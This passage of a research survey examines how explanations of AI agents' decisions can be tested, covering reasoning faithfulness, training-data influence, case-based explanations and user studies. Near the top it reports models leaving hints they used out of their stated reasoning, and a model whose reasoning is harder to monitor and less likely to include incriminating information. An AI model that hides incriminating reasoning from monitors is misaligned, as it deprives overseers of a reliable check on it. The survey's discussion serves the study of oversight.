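The method comes from experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2025. According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, and he attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Neither set of figures therefore gives a general rate at which models disclose their reasons, though in both studies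 models often failed to acknowledge hints they had used.

Models may also report some influences more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If agents behave in the same way, the log might be less likely to include an ordinary influence, such as a course's price, than a suspicious one.

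Tests with planted hints may not show how openly models reason when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without such hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning was that a model gave the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether A is the better course for a company, and yes again when asked separately whether B is. Each argument might look reasonable alone, but together they suggest that something else, such as a preference for saying yes, produced both answers. Models trained to reason at length did better in these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

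OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall.

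None of this makes stated reasoning useless. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can remain highly informative for monitoring even if it does not mirror the model's computation. A rough calculation shows how informative silence might be. Suppose that price influences half of an agent's recommendations, that the agent mentions price in 70 per cent of those cases, and that it never mentions price otherwise. If the reasoning for one recommendation does not mention price, the probability that price influenced it is

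(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23.

The silence reduces the probability from 50 per cent to 23 per cent, which is useful but far from proof. At the 35.5 per cent rate for the models' supposed earlier answers, the probability would fall only to 39 per cent. An admission is better evidence than silence, especially if it reflects badly on the agent.

### What a similar case can claim

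When a program shows a past client beside a recommendation, the manager may take this to mean that the agent used the client's case, that the two requests are alike, or that the case influenced the agent during training. Each of these can be true without the others.

The design of a CBR system guarantees that it used the case, but not that the case explains the whole decision. Suppose a CBR version of the course agent also has the price filter. It first retrieves a client who wanted the same four skills and took C, but the filter rejects C. The agent moves to the next most similar client, who took A. That client's case did produce the recommendation, but the manager cannot learn from it why the agent did not recommend C.

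A retrieved case can be similar to the current one without showing what caused the decision. According to Keane and Kenny, pairing a neural network with a case retriever succeeds only if the weights taken from the network reflect its function with high fidelity. But a retriever with poor weights will still find cases that look relevant.

Language models can avoid borrowed weights by measuring similarity internally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a method that ranks training texts by their similarity under the model's own encoder, the component that turns text into numbers for its predictions. The paper claims only that the model represents the texts similarly. It expressly does not claim that they influenced the model's training.

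That restraint is justified. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that similarity-based methods assume the closest examples contributed most, which is not always true. Suppose a course recommender learned from 500 nearly identical clients. The one most similar to the manager may have contributed almost nothing, because the system would have learned the same thing from the other 499.

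### Estimating the influence of a training example

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how much the prediction changes. In the definition by Koh and Liang (2017), the change is in the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the answer in question:

influence = loss without the example − loss with the example, where loss = −ln(probability of the answer).

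Suppose a recommender learned from 1,000 past clients and gives course A a probability of 0.80. The loss is −ln 0.80 ≈ 0.22. After the developers remove one client and retrain, the probability falls to 0.60 and the loss rises to 0.51, so this client's influence is about 0.29. Removing a different client instead lowers the probability only to 0.79, for an influence of about 0.01. The developers could truthfully tell the manager that the recommendation depends much more on the first client than on the second.

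Measuring every client's effect this way would require retraining the recommender 1,000 times, so researchers use approximations. Koh and Liang's influence function uses gradients, which show how training on an example would push the model's parameters. If two examples push the parameters in the same direction, training on one should improve the prediction for the other. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) also describes a method that adds up the changes in loss on the new case each time the model trained on a given example. Another approach, which takes more computation, trains many models on random subsets of the data and estimates how much each example's presence affects the result.

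In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 measures for choosing the most relevant training example. In one test, of fidelity, they ranked the training examples by relevance for a trained model and for a model with random parameters, which had learned nothing. If a measure produces nearly the same ranking for both, it depends little on the model and cannot explain its predictions. Seven of the 14 failed this test.

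Two further tests concern plausibility, or whether the example would convince a user. In the first, an image that the model classified as a cat should come with a picture of a cat. In the second, the model has only the classes "animal" and "vehicle", but a cat should still come with another cat, not a frog. The table gives results for five of the measures, with the average share of cases that passed each plausibility test.

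| How the method chooses an example | Depends on the model? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the inputs (cosine) | No | 67% | 62% |
| Similarity in all the network's hidden layers (cosine) | Not reliably | 87% | 74% |
| Similarity in the last hidden layer (cosine) | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Similarity of gradients (cosine) | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

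The second and fourth rows show that fidelity and plausibility can differ widely. Comparing all the hidden layers usually produced a convincing example, but on some data the ranking hardly changed when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. The influence function depended on the model, but it usually chose an example from the wrong class.

Hanawa and colleagues traced the influence function's poor results to a few training examples with extremely large gradients, which it selected for many different inputs. The last measure avoids this problem by comparing only the directions of the gradients, and they recommend it in practice. But an example's influence on the model also depends on the size of its gradient, so the recommended measure finds more convincing examples partly by ignoring a factor that affects influence.

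A method can also pass the randomisation test without giving a meaningful explanation. For example, a program that used the network's parameters to shuffle the training examples would pass, because a different network would give a different order. Hanawa and colleagues therefore describe all three tests as minimal requirements.

Later research still finds that a few examples dominate the explanations. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* notes that examples with a high loss affect the whole model and so turn up as explanations for many inputs. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) adds that these examples are often outliers or mislabelled. Such an example may have influenced the prediction, but if a program shows the same mislabelled client to every manager, the explanation is no more specific than a description of the scoring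 rule. Some newer methods lower the scores of examples that influence every prediction, which better explains why this prediction differs from others but gives a less complete account of what produced it.

Even a perfect estimate of the training examples' influence would cover only the trained model, so it would miss the price filter if the filter runs outside the recommender.

### Planting a known cause

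Disputes about fidelity are hard to settle because researchers seldom know what really caused a decision. They can avoid this problem by planting a cause themselves, as Young did with hints, and counting how often an explanation reveals it. The same test could compare design models, records and precedents on one agent:

1. Run the course agent on 400 requests, once with the price filter and once without it, and note which recommendations change.
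2. Have each explainer produce an explanation for every run, without telling its developers about the filter.
3. Ask raters, who do not know which runs had the filter, whether each explanation states that price ruled out a course.

Two rates then summarise each explainer's performance:

detection rate = explanations that name the filter ÷ decisions that the filter changed

false-alarm rate = explanations that name the filter ÷ the same decisions run without it

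If the filter changes 100 recommendations, and an explainer names it in 70 of those runs and in 5 of the 100 matching runs without it, the rates are 70 and 5 per cent. The second rate is needed because an explainer that added "price may have played a part" to every answer would score 100 per cent on the first.

The 300 requests for which the filter made no difference are also useful, because an explanation based on an updated design model would still mention the filter. That explanation would describe the agent correctly but would not identify what caused the recommendation, so raters should score the description and the cause separately.

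The choice of cause could decide the result in advance. A design model written before the filter existed is bound to miss it, so a test that used only undocumented filters would be unfair to design models. Researchers would need to plant causes in several places:

| Where the cause is | Example | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The documented design | The scoring rule counts Python twice | The design model, and a record of the calculation |
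| Undocumented code | The price filter | A record that covers that step |
| One faulty run | Python disappears from the request | A record of the request before and after |
| The text a language model reads | A note that the manager's boss prefers A | The model's stated reasoning, if it is faithful |
| The case base | One past client whose removal changes the result | The precedent, if the agent reasons from cases |
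| The training data | Fifty invented clients who took A | An estimate of training influence |

For the last row, the researchers would train one recommender with the invented clients and one without them, select the requests on which the two disagree, and check whether the invented clients rank among the most influential examples. This would be a stricter test of influence estimates than comparing a trained model with a random one, because the method would have to find the right examples, whereas the comparison with a random model only requires it to find different ones.

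The raters would also need a rule for what counts as naming a cause. In Young's experiment, either 54 or 97 per cent of the hints from the professor counted as acknowledged, depending on the procedure. A gap that large could change which of two explainers ranks higher.

*Vision* (2026) proposes a related check, which is to change the factors an explanation names and see whether the decision changes. Like replay, this can expose a reason that made no difference, but it cannot find a cause that the explanation left out. Planting a cause does test for omissions, but planted causes are simpler and more conspicuous than many real ones. An explainer that finds a planted price filter might therefore still miss subtler causes, though one that misses the filter will probably miss those too.

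## What people learn from general and from specific explanations

An explanation that correctly identifies the price filter as the cause helps only if the manager understands it and uses it well. Researchers test this by asking people to rate explanations, to predict what a system will do, or to decide whether its advice is wrong. These tests can give different results. A manager might give the highest rating to the story of a satisfied client but wrongly predict that the agent will recommend the £2,400 course to the next company that needs all four skills. Many experiments collected only ratings, so they are better evidence of what people like than of what they learn.

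### Understanding how a system behaves

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared several kinds of explanation in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. More than 200 participants saw examples of a system's decisions and then took a test on how it worked. "Why" explanations gave the conditions that had led to a decision, and "why not" explanations gave the conditions that a different decision would have needed. "How to" explanations were more general, since they stated what would produce a given result, and "what if" explanations let people try out inputs. People who saw "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. "Why not" explanations led to lower understanding, but people who saw them still performed adequately.

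This is evidence that people can learn about a system from explanations of single decisions, at least if its rule is easy to infer. The explanation "A covers three of your four skills and B covers two" reveals most of the course agent's scoring rule. With a more complicated system, people have to guess much more, and they may not notice how much they are guessing.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this effect among people with little technical knowledge of AI. Participants played private lenders on an invented lending website, where a model predicted whether each borrower would miss a payment. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which used seven features of each loan request. Participants saw a table of 16 requests, with each feature coloured according to its Shapley value, an estimate of how much it moved the prediction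 for that request away from the average. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32 per cent. Participants could also load more requests, or invent one and see the prediction.

Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7, then wrote down how the model worked, took a test and saw their results. They rated their understanding again after each step. Forty participants worked with a moderator, and another 107 worked alone online.

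| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group more confident, but the test results left them less confident than they had been before they saw any explanation. Six of the eight test questions asked which of five ranges contained the model's prediction, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give about 6/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.9 correct answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned something, but much less than their ratings suggested. The moderated group spent more than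 twice as long exploring the explanations as the online group, but averaged only about 0.2 more correct answers.

Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They first demonstrated it with everyday things such as bicycles, which most people think they understand until they have to explain them. In Chromik and colleagues' experiment, writing an explanation significantly reduced participants' confidence only when a moderator was present. Most online participants had to see their wrong answers before they became less confident.

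No group received a general account, so the experiment does not show that one would have done better. No one took the test before seeing the explanations, so it is also unclear how much of the small gain over guessing the explanations caused. A general description could create the same illusion. "I recommend the course that covers most of your skills" is easy to understand, and a manager who reads it may feel sure of her next prediction even though the price filter will make it wrong.

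*Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, summarises a 2023 experiment by Warren and colleagues that tested two kinds of specific explanation for a program that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. Counterfactual explanations ("if he had drunk less, he would have been under") helped people predict the program's judgements slightly more than causal explanations did. The experiment also raised the concern that people overestimate how well they understand causes.

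Explanations can be too short as well as too specific. Kulesza and colleagues found that people understood a system best when its explanations were both accurate and complete. But complete explanations are longer, and other studies have found that long, complicated explanations make people perform worse at their task. A developer therefore cannot fix a misleading explanation of one decision just by attaching the whole design document.

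### Cases, rules and wrong advice

Past cases are usually short, and people tend to find them convincing. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey tested this in 2003, in what Gates and Leake believe was the first experiment on past cases as explanations. The 37 participants saw predictions of whether drinkers were over the limit, supported by a past case, by a rule or by nothing, and judged how convincing each was. They found cases clearly more convincing than rules. Each rule supported a single prediction and did not describe the whole program, so the experiment did not quite compare specific explanations with general ones.

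A later experiment by van der Waa and colleagues makes this result look less encouraging. *Position* (Dodge, 2022) quotes their finding that both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither rules nor examples improved their performance compared with no explanation. Cases may therefore be more persuasive than rules but teach people less.

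How much harm persuasion does depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose an agent gives 100 recommendations, and managers accept 80 per cent of them whether they are right or wrong. A persuasive explanation raises this to 90 per cent. A manager decides well if she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one:

| Right recommendations | Good decisions at 80% acceptance | Good decisions at 90% acceptance |
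|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 72 + 2 = 74 | 81 + 1 = 82 |
| 30 of 100 | 24 + 14 = 38 | 27 + 7 = 34 |

The explanation appears to improve the managers' decisions when the agent is good, although they have become no better at telling right advice from wrong. The same explanation makes their decisions worse when the agent is bad. An experiment that uses only correct advice cannot show whether an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong.

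Gates and colleagues tested different ways of presenting a case and included wrong advice. Each participant worked through 12 drinkers, and the program's prediction was wrong for about half of them, though nobody told the participants this. The program showed the most similar past drinker alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in prose, or with a counterexample (the most similar drinker whose result was the opposite). Participants scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it informed them about the program's decision, how convincing it was, and how much they would trust the program in future.

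The 89 people who completed all the trials generally responded well to the cases. Adding a comparison to the case did not significantly change the scores, but adding a counterexample lowered them. For example, 54 to 58 per cent of participants, depending on the version of the program, scored the table higher than the counterexample for good information, while 23 or 24 per cent scored the counterexample higher.

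Some participants had used a conversational version of the program, which asked one question at a time and so partly revealed how it searched for the case. Gates and colleagues expected this to improve the scores, but found no significant effect. They concluded that the case itself matters most and that developers may not need to explain how the program found it. This is probably true for drinking, where people can judge for themselves whether two drinkers are alike, but it may not hold for tumours or legal contracts. Each version of the program had only 26 to 33 users, most with a background in science or technology, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The questions also explained little about retrieval, since they did not show how the program weighed the answers.

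Counterexamples scored low, but a less convincing explanation may be more useful when a program is wrong about half the time, as this one was. Seeing a similar drinker with the opposite result gives users a reason to doubt the program. Earlier work by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh is consistent with this. They tested the bronchiolitis program with 106 experts in one study and 14 in another. Counterexamples made little difference overall, but they were useful when the experts thought a recommendation was incorrect.

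Whether a prediction was correct affected the scores in Gates and colleagues' experiment. They suspect that people gave lower scores when the prediction was wrong, but they could not establish the direction of the effect from their analysis. Even if they are right, we cannot calculate how many errors the cases helped participants catch, because participants only rated the explanations and were not asked which predictions were wrong.

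Kenny, Keane and colleagues (2021) studied mistakes more directly, by showing examples alongside the output of a black-box classifier and varying how often the classifier was wrong. Gates and colleagues report that the studies had 184 participants and that the examples mainly affected how people understood the classifier's misclassifications. Examples such as the zeros that look like a 6 can help a developer trace a network's error and repair it, but they can also make the error look so natural that a clerk who has to catch misread postcodes might excuse it.

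There is even less evidence about the rest of the CBR process. Gates and Leake found human experiments for only five of the 16 projects in their survey. Two were the studies by Cunningham and by Doyle, and the other three had 12, 11 and two participants. Nearly all of the five tested whether people liked seeing a case. Only the one with two participants, both experts in drug design, tested an explanation of why two cases were similar. No project had tested an explanation of how a program adapted an old solution. So there is no direct evidence on whether managers would benefit from learning that the CBR course agent swapped a course in R for one in Python.

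### Judging whether a decision was fair

People affected by a decision may care less about predicting the system than about whether it treated them fairly. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented scenarios in which an algorithm's decision had denied someone a loan, a promotion, cheap car insurance or their seat on an overbooked flight, or had frozen their bank account. Each decision was explained in one of four ways: by how much each factor counted, by statistics for similar groups, by what change would have altered the decision, or by describing a similar past customer, such as Claire, the driver from the insurance example.

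Nineteen people discussed the scenarios aloud in a laboratory. In an online experiment, 325 people each saw either one style of explanation or none throughout, and rated whether they understood the decision and whether it was fair and deserved. Differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanations. Style did have an effect in another experiment, where 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, as if four lenders or insurers had each refused her. They judged the process less fair and the factors less appropriate when the explanation was a past case, especially compared with a statement of what would have changed the decision.

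Comments from the laboratory participants suggest why. One objected that Joel's poor performance did not mean that Jing would perform badly too. Another approved of telling a borrower that an extra £2,000 of income would have been enough, because it gave him something to do. They were reacting to the practice of judging one person by others as much as to the explanation. A case makes this practice obvious, which a list of weighted factors can hide.

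Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand for imaginary systems. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, generated the same four styles automatically from a working model, which predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. They classed two of the styles as global and two as local:

| Style | Scope | What a participant might read |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Global | Having no prior convictions counts strongly towards a "will not reoffend" prediction |
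| Demographic | Global | 54% of people with no juvenile convictions did not reoffend |
| Sensitivity | Local | If Nolan had been white, the model would have predicted that he would not reoffend |
| Case-based | Local | Ten people in the training data were identical to Iliana, and six of them reoffended |

Each of the 160 participants judged six defendants using one style of explanation. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. The experiment therefore included decisions that were unfair by a stated definition, which most studies of fairness lack. Half the participants saw a model trained on the original data, and half saw one trained on data the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias.

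Participants rated the decisions that depended on race as less fair than the others, and local explanations widened this gap. The sensitivity style widened it significantly more than the influence style did (*p* = 0.02, which means that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50 if the two styles had the same effect). Case-based explanations also appeared to widen it more than the influence style did, but the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.07). Global explanations instead made people who already trusted machine learning even more confident that the decisions were fair.

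This is some of the best evidence for explaining individual decisions. A list of weights shows that race counts a little in general, but readers have to work out which defendants are close enough to the borderline for it to matter. The sensitivity explanation identifies those defendants for them. But it helped only participants who already thought that using race was wrong. About a third considered it fair or were neutral, and telling them that race had changed the prediction did not make them object.

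Case-based explanations again received the lowest fairness ratings, though the differences from the global styles were marginal (*p* = 0.06 and 0.08). These average ratings are hard to interpret because some of the decisions were unfair, and an ideal explanation would lower the ratings of only those decisions. The gap between the ratings of fair and unfair decisions is a better measure, and on that measure cases did at least as well as the global explanations.

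### The dispute over showing cases

Dodge interprets these results less favorably, citing both experiments, along with van der Waa's, as evidence that people dislike case-based explanations. He would use such explanations only for systems that work by comparing cases.

He also argues that the same degree of similarity can mean very different things depending on how close the cases are to a threshold. A difference of 100 miles a month does not affect the premiums of two drivers who are both far below the threshold for a higher premium, but if they are close to it, the same difference may put them on opposite sides. Missing information adds to the problem, because two drivers may look alike only because the insurer knows nothing about their drinking or their willingness to take risks.

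He also argues that some explanations contradict the predictions they are meant to support. In 16 per cent of the test cases in the data from the 2019 experiment, the model predicted an outcome that fewer than half of the people with identical features had. For example, a program would have to tell a defendant that he will probably reoffend because four of the ten people like him did.

One can accept nearly all of this and still defend explanation by cases. The self-refuting explanation reflects badly on the model, but it is very useful to the defendant's lawyer, who learns that the past cases do not support the prediction. A list of weights would have hidden that. One participant in 2019 complained that a defendant had been compared with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half reoffended. Dodge counts the complaint against the explanation, but it is also a sensible judgement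 of weak evidence. The model's confidence averaged only 52 per cent for the defendants whose race changed the prediction in the original data.

This reply supports using cases to justify decisions, not to explain how the model works. Dodge's claim that users dislike cases also needs qualifying. People preferred cases to rules for judging whether a drinker was over the limit, but disliked them for deciding whether someone deserved a loan or bail. Alcohol affects similar bodies in similar ways, so another drinker's result seems relevant. Another borrower's failure to repay may seem irrelevant because it was that borrower's fault. If that explains the difference, the course agent is probably closer to the drinking example. A manager has little reason to resent hearing that a similar company liked course A, so she also has little reason to question it.

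### Learning about an agent from a few of its actions

The systems in these experiments made one decision at a time. An agent that plays a game or drives a car makes thousands of decisions, and nobody can watch them all or read an explanation of each. Researchers have therefore looked for a small set of episodes that would give people an accurate general impression of the agent.

HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, chooses the moments at which the agent's choice matters most. It works for agents that estimate a Q-value for each action, the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula for the importance of a state *s*:

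I(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s

HIGHLIGHTS measures a state's importance by the difference in expected reward between the best and worst actions. The difference is small if all actions lead to about the same reward, and large if one of them would be a disaster. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and keeps a summary of fixed size. When a new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, the new state replaces it. HIGHLIGHTS also stores the moments before and after the new state so that people can watch a short clip.

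Some later studies subtract the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. Invented values for an agent that plays Pacman show what difference this makes:

| Situation | Left | Up | Right | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 12 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Ghost on the right | 30 | 29 | −5 | 35 | 1 |
| Ghosts above and on the right | 25 | −6 | −8 | 33 | 31 |
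| Ghost that can be eaten on the left | 60 | 35 | 34 | 26 | 25 |

With room for two clips, the original formula selects the two escapes, so a viewer might conclude that the agent only runs away. The alternative replaces the easier escape, in which two of the three directions were safe, with a clip of the agent eating a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV makes it less likely that similar escapes fill the summary. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

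In the original user study of HIGHLIGHTS, a method for choosing clips of an agent's behaviour, participants watched clips of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips judged the agents' relative skill correctly, and that the method did better than other ways of choosing clips. So a few specific episodes can teach people something general about an agent. Unlike the ratings of case-based explanations, this study measured whether people's judgements were correct.

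Judging which of three agents plays best is still fairly easy, because it does not require knowing what any of them will do next. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also notes that the selected clips show an agent's best performance, and argues that people need to see other moments to learn its limitations. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that an important state is not necessarily one the agent is aiming for. For example, a person who sees Pacman dodge ghosts ten times learns how well he dodges but may not learn where he was trying to go.

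Explanations of single actions can fill that gap. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a breakdown of the reward the agent expected from each action. Its Pacman agents received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 to 160 for each ghost eaten, and −10 for dying. At a junction, the breakdown might show that the agent expected 8 points from going left, all from normal pills, and 7 from going right, with 2 from pills and 5 from ghosts. The viewer could then see that the agent went left because the extra points it expected from pills outweighed those it expected from ghosts.

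These agents also show the risk of relying on the design alone. The agent trained on these rewards without any special weighting focused very strongly on normal pills, the least valuable item on the list of points. The list is a correct part of the agent's design, but someone who read only the list would probably expect the agent to hunt ghosts. A few clips of the agent would have corrected that expectation.

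*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared what people learned about a game-playing agent from reward breakdowns and from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected a decision. Participants described in their own words how the agent worked. Of the 46 people who mentioned that it tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward breakdowns. People who had seen the saliency maps were better at noticing that it changed its behaviour when it expected to die. The reward breakdowns also revealed that the agent had learned to overestimate the penalty it could expect for attacking its own side. So people learned general facts about the agent from explanations of single actions, and which facts they learned depended on the type of explanation.

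Such errors also affect HIGHLIGHTS, because it uses the agent's own estimates to decide what is important. If an agent wrongly predicts disaster in a harmless corridor, the summary will include the corridor. If its estimates miss a real danger, it will rate all the actions there as equally good, and the summary will leave that moment out. People may therefore get the least accurate picture of the agents they most need to understand.

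*Why?* (2021) describes an interface that displays an overview of an agent's states. Users can select a state, see the value of every available action and follow the path the agent would take. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a way to compare two agents by selecting moments when the agents disagree about what to do. These moments would be useful to a manager choosing between two course agents, since both would answer most requests the same way.

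Viewers of clips have to work out the pattern behind the agent's actions themselves. *From Actions to Words* instead describes the agent's behaviour in a written summary, and compares this with a HIGHLIGHTS baseline in a user study. A written summary can state a pattern that a viewer might miss, such as a preference for normal pills. But it can also overstate a pattern, and a reader who has seen no clips can't tell when it does.

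None of these experiments explained an agent built on a language model. The closest evidence is from the trial of SAMI, in which several students said they found its answers clear, which is again a rating. HIGHLIGHTS would need changes for such an agent, which normally has no Q-values to compare. An explainer could instead rerun a task from several points in its log, force a different action at each, and select the points where the result changed most. This would take a lot of computation for long tasks, but the selection would be based on what happened in the reruns rather than on the agent's own account of which moments mattered.

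### Comparing the approaches on one agent

These studies used different systems, tasks and measures, so their results cannot be combined to find out whether people learn more from a design account than from a record or a precedent. A single experiment on the course agent could compare the three kinds of explanation directly, using planted faults like the price filter.

Researchers would randomly assign training managers to five groups. One would read a design account, one would see decision records, one would see similar past clients, and one would get both the design account and the records. The last group would read a text of similar length about staff training that didn't mention the agent, so that researchers could check whether any benefit came just from spending more time thinking about courses.

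Everyone would study the same 20 recommendations with their group's material and then rate the material. Next, they would predict, without explanations, what the agent would recommend for ten new requests. Half of these requests should be unusual, such as a request for Python alone, and the rest similar to those already studied, because someone who has memorised a few examples can do well on familiar requests without understanding the rule.

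In the final part, they would see 20 more recommendations, now with explanations, and decide whether to accept each one. Ten would be faulty. In some, the filter would have removed a better course, and in others the agent would have lost a skill from the request. The researchers would pay participants for good decisions, and score each group by

error detection = share of faulty recommendations rejected − share of sound recommendations rejected.

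The subtraction is necessary because a manager who rejects everything would catch every fault. With it, she scores 100 − 100 = 0, the same as a manager who accepts everything.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | Rating out of 7 | Correct predictions out of 10 | Faulty rejected | Sound rejected | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design account | 4.8 | 8 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
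| Decision record | 4.5 | 6 | 70% | 25% | 45 points |
| Similar client | 5.9 | 4 | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

Here each approach would do better on a different measure, and a researcher who collected only the ratings would recommend the similar client. The real figures could easily differ, since managers might find the records too tedious to read or might guess the scoring rule from a few past clients.

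The experiment should also ask people how well they understand the agent before and after they see their test results, as Chromik and colleagues did. The kind of explanation followed by the largest drop in self-rated understanding would be the one that creates the strongest illusion of understanding. Chromik and colleagues could not make this comparison in their own study.

It would need more people than most of the studies above. Suppose one kind of explanation leads 60 per cent of managers to reject a particular faulty recommendation, and another leads 75 per cent to do so. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, the researchers would need about

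7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

people in each group, or roughly 750 in all. Asking each person about 20 recommendations would reduce this number, though not by a factor of 20, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

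## What each approach costs and what the law requires

Testing explanations on 750 managers would be expensive, but researchers would only have to do it once. A company that explains its agent to users has to keep paying for as long as the agent runs. It also has to decide how much to disclose, and for some decisions the law sets a minimum.

### The work of writing, storing and updating

Most of the work on a design model comes before the first explanation. Sushri and colleagues report that VERA's core developers wrote its TMK model by hand from the software documentation, then converted it by hand into JSON, a format that programs can read easily. They do not quantify the effort, which depends on how much detail the model includes. The nearest figures come from Dass and colleagues, who found that an expert needed six to seven hours to write each model of a skill taught in a course, or about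 two hours when a language model wrote the first draft. A model of a complicated agent could take much longer.

Developers have to keep the design model up to date as the software changes. Suppose the developers of the course agent release a new version every week, and ten of the 52 releases in a year alter a step that the design model describes. If they spend 15 minutes checking each release and two hours on each revision, the total is 13 + 20 = 33 hours a year. The checks may be easier to neglect than the revisions, because most checks find nothing. But without them, a colleague can add a price filter and leave the design model out of date. Murdock's SIRRINE reduced this risk by running agents directly from their models, but developers have to build the agent that way from the start.

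Software writes the decision records, and the developers' main task is to decide in advance what it should record. If the record starts after the price filter, nobody can recover that step later. Developers also have to label each record with the request, date and software version, or an explainer can't find the right one.

Storing logs is probably cheap for most agents. If an agent built on a language model handles 1,000 requests a day and each log is 200 kilobytes, a year of logs is about 73 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Published figures are scarce and hard to compare. Johnson counted several hundred stored items for a run of the simulated fighter pilot, and van Lent and colleagues counted up to tens of thousands of log entries for a mission, but these counts don't measure the cost of storage.

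Reading the records can cost far more. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. That case was exceptional, but investigating even an ordinary complaint can require more than a log. Rerunning a decision also requires the model that made it, and if a company rents its model, the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

A case base needs enough cases to cover the problems that users bring, which is difficult even for a simple subject. Gates and colleagues used data on drinkers that contained 85 cases with five features: gender, build, amount drunk, meal and time spent drinking. If these had two, three, five, four and four possible values, there would be 2 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 480 combinations, and 85 cases could match at most 18 per cent of them exactly. Similar cases can fill many of the gaps, but a user with an unusual combination may get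 a precedent that has little to do with her.

Cases also go out of date. If the college drops statistics from course A, the cases of satisfied clients who took A for statistics become misleading precedents. Someone has to find those cases and stop the agent from retrieving them. It is safer to archive them than to delete them, because the company might still have to explain last year's recommendations, which relied on them. The explainer should be able to search the archive, but the agent should not.

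Removing duplicates saves time but can weaken explanations. Suppose 40 clients asked for SQL and statistics and took A, and 36 of them were pleased. One of these cases is enough for the agent to recommend A to the next such client. But a manager who wants to know whether A is a good choice learns much more from "36 of 40" than from one satisfied client. The developers could keep one case for retrieval and store the count with it. The systems discussed here have no reported figures for the cost of this upkeep.

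### What an explanation gives away

A design account may have to describe scoring rules, which companies often regard as trade secrets. People can also exploit a rule once they know it. If a college learns that the course agent ranks courses by coverage, it might list "Python" in the catalogue for a course that spends ten minutes on it.

Keeping the general rule secret offers limited protection if the company answers specific questions. A competitor could ask the course agent for Python alone and learn that A scores 0 and B scores 1.00. If the competitor then asked for SQL and Python and learned that A scores 0.50 and B scores 1.00, it could probably guess the formula. Explanations can reveal more complicated models in the same way. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, cite experiments in which other researchers reconstructed a model from explanations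 of its individual predictions, including explanations of what would have changed the prediction. They consider it unavoidable that people with access to a model can copy its behaviour.

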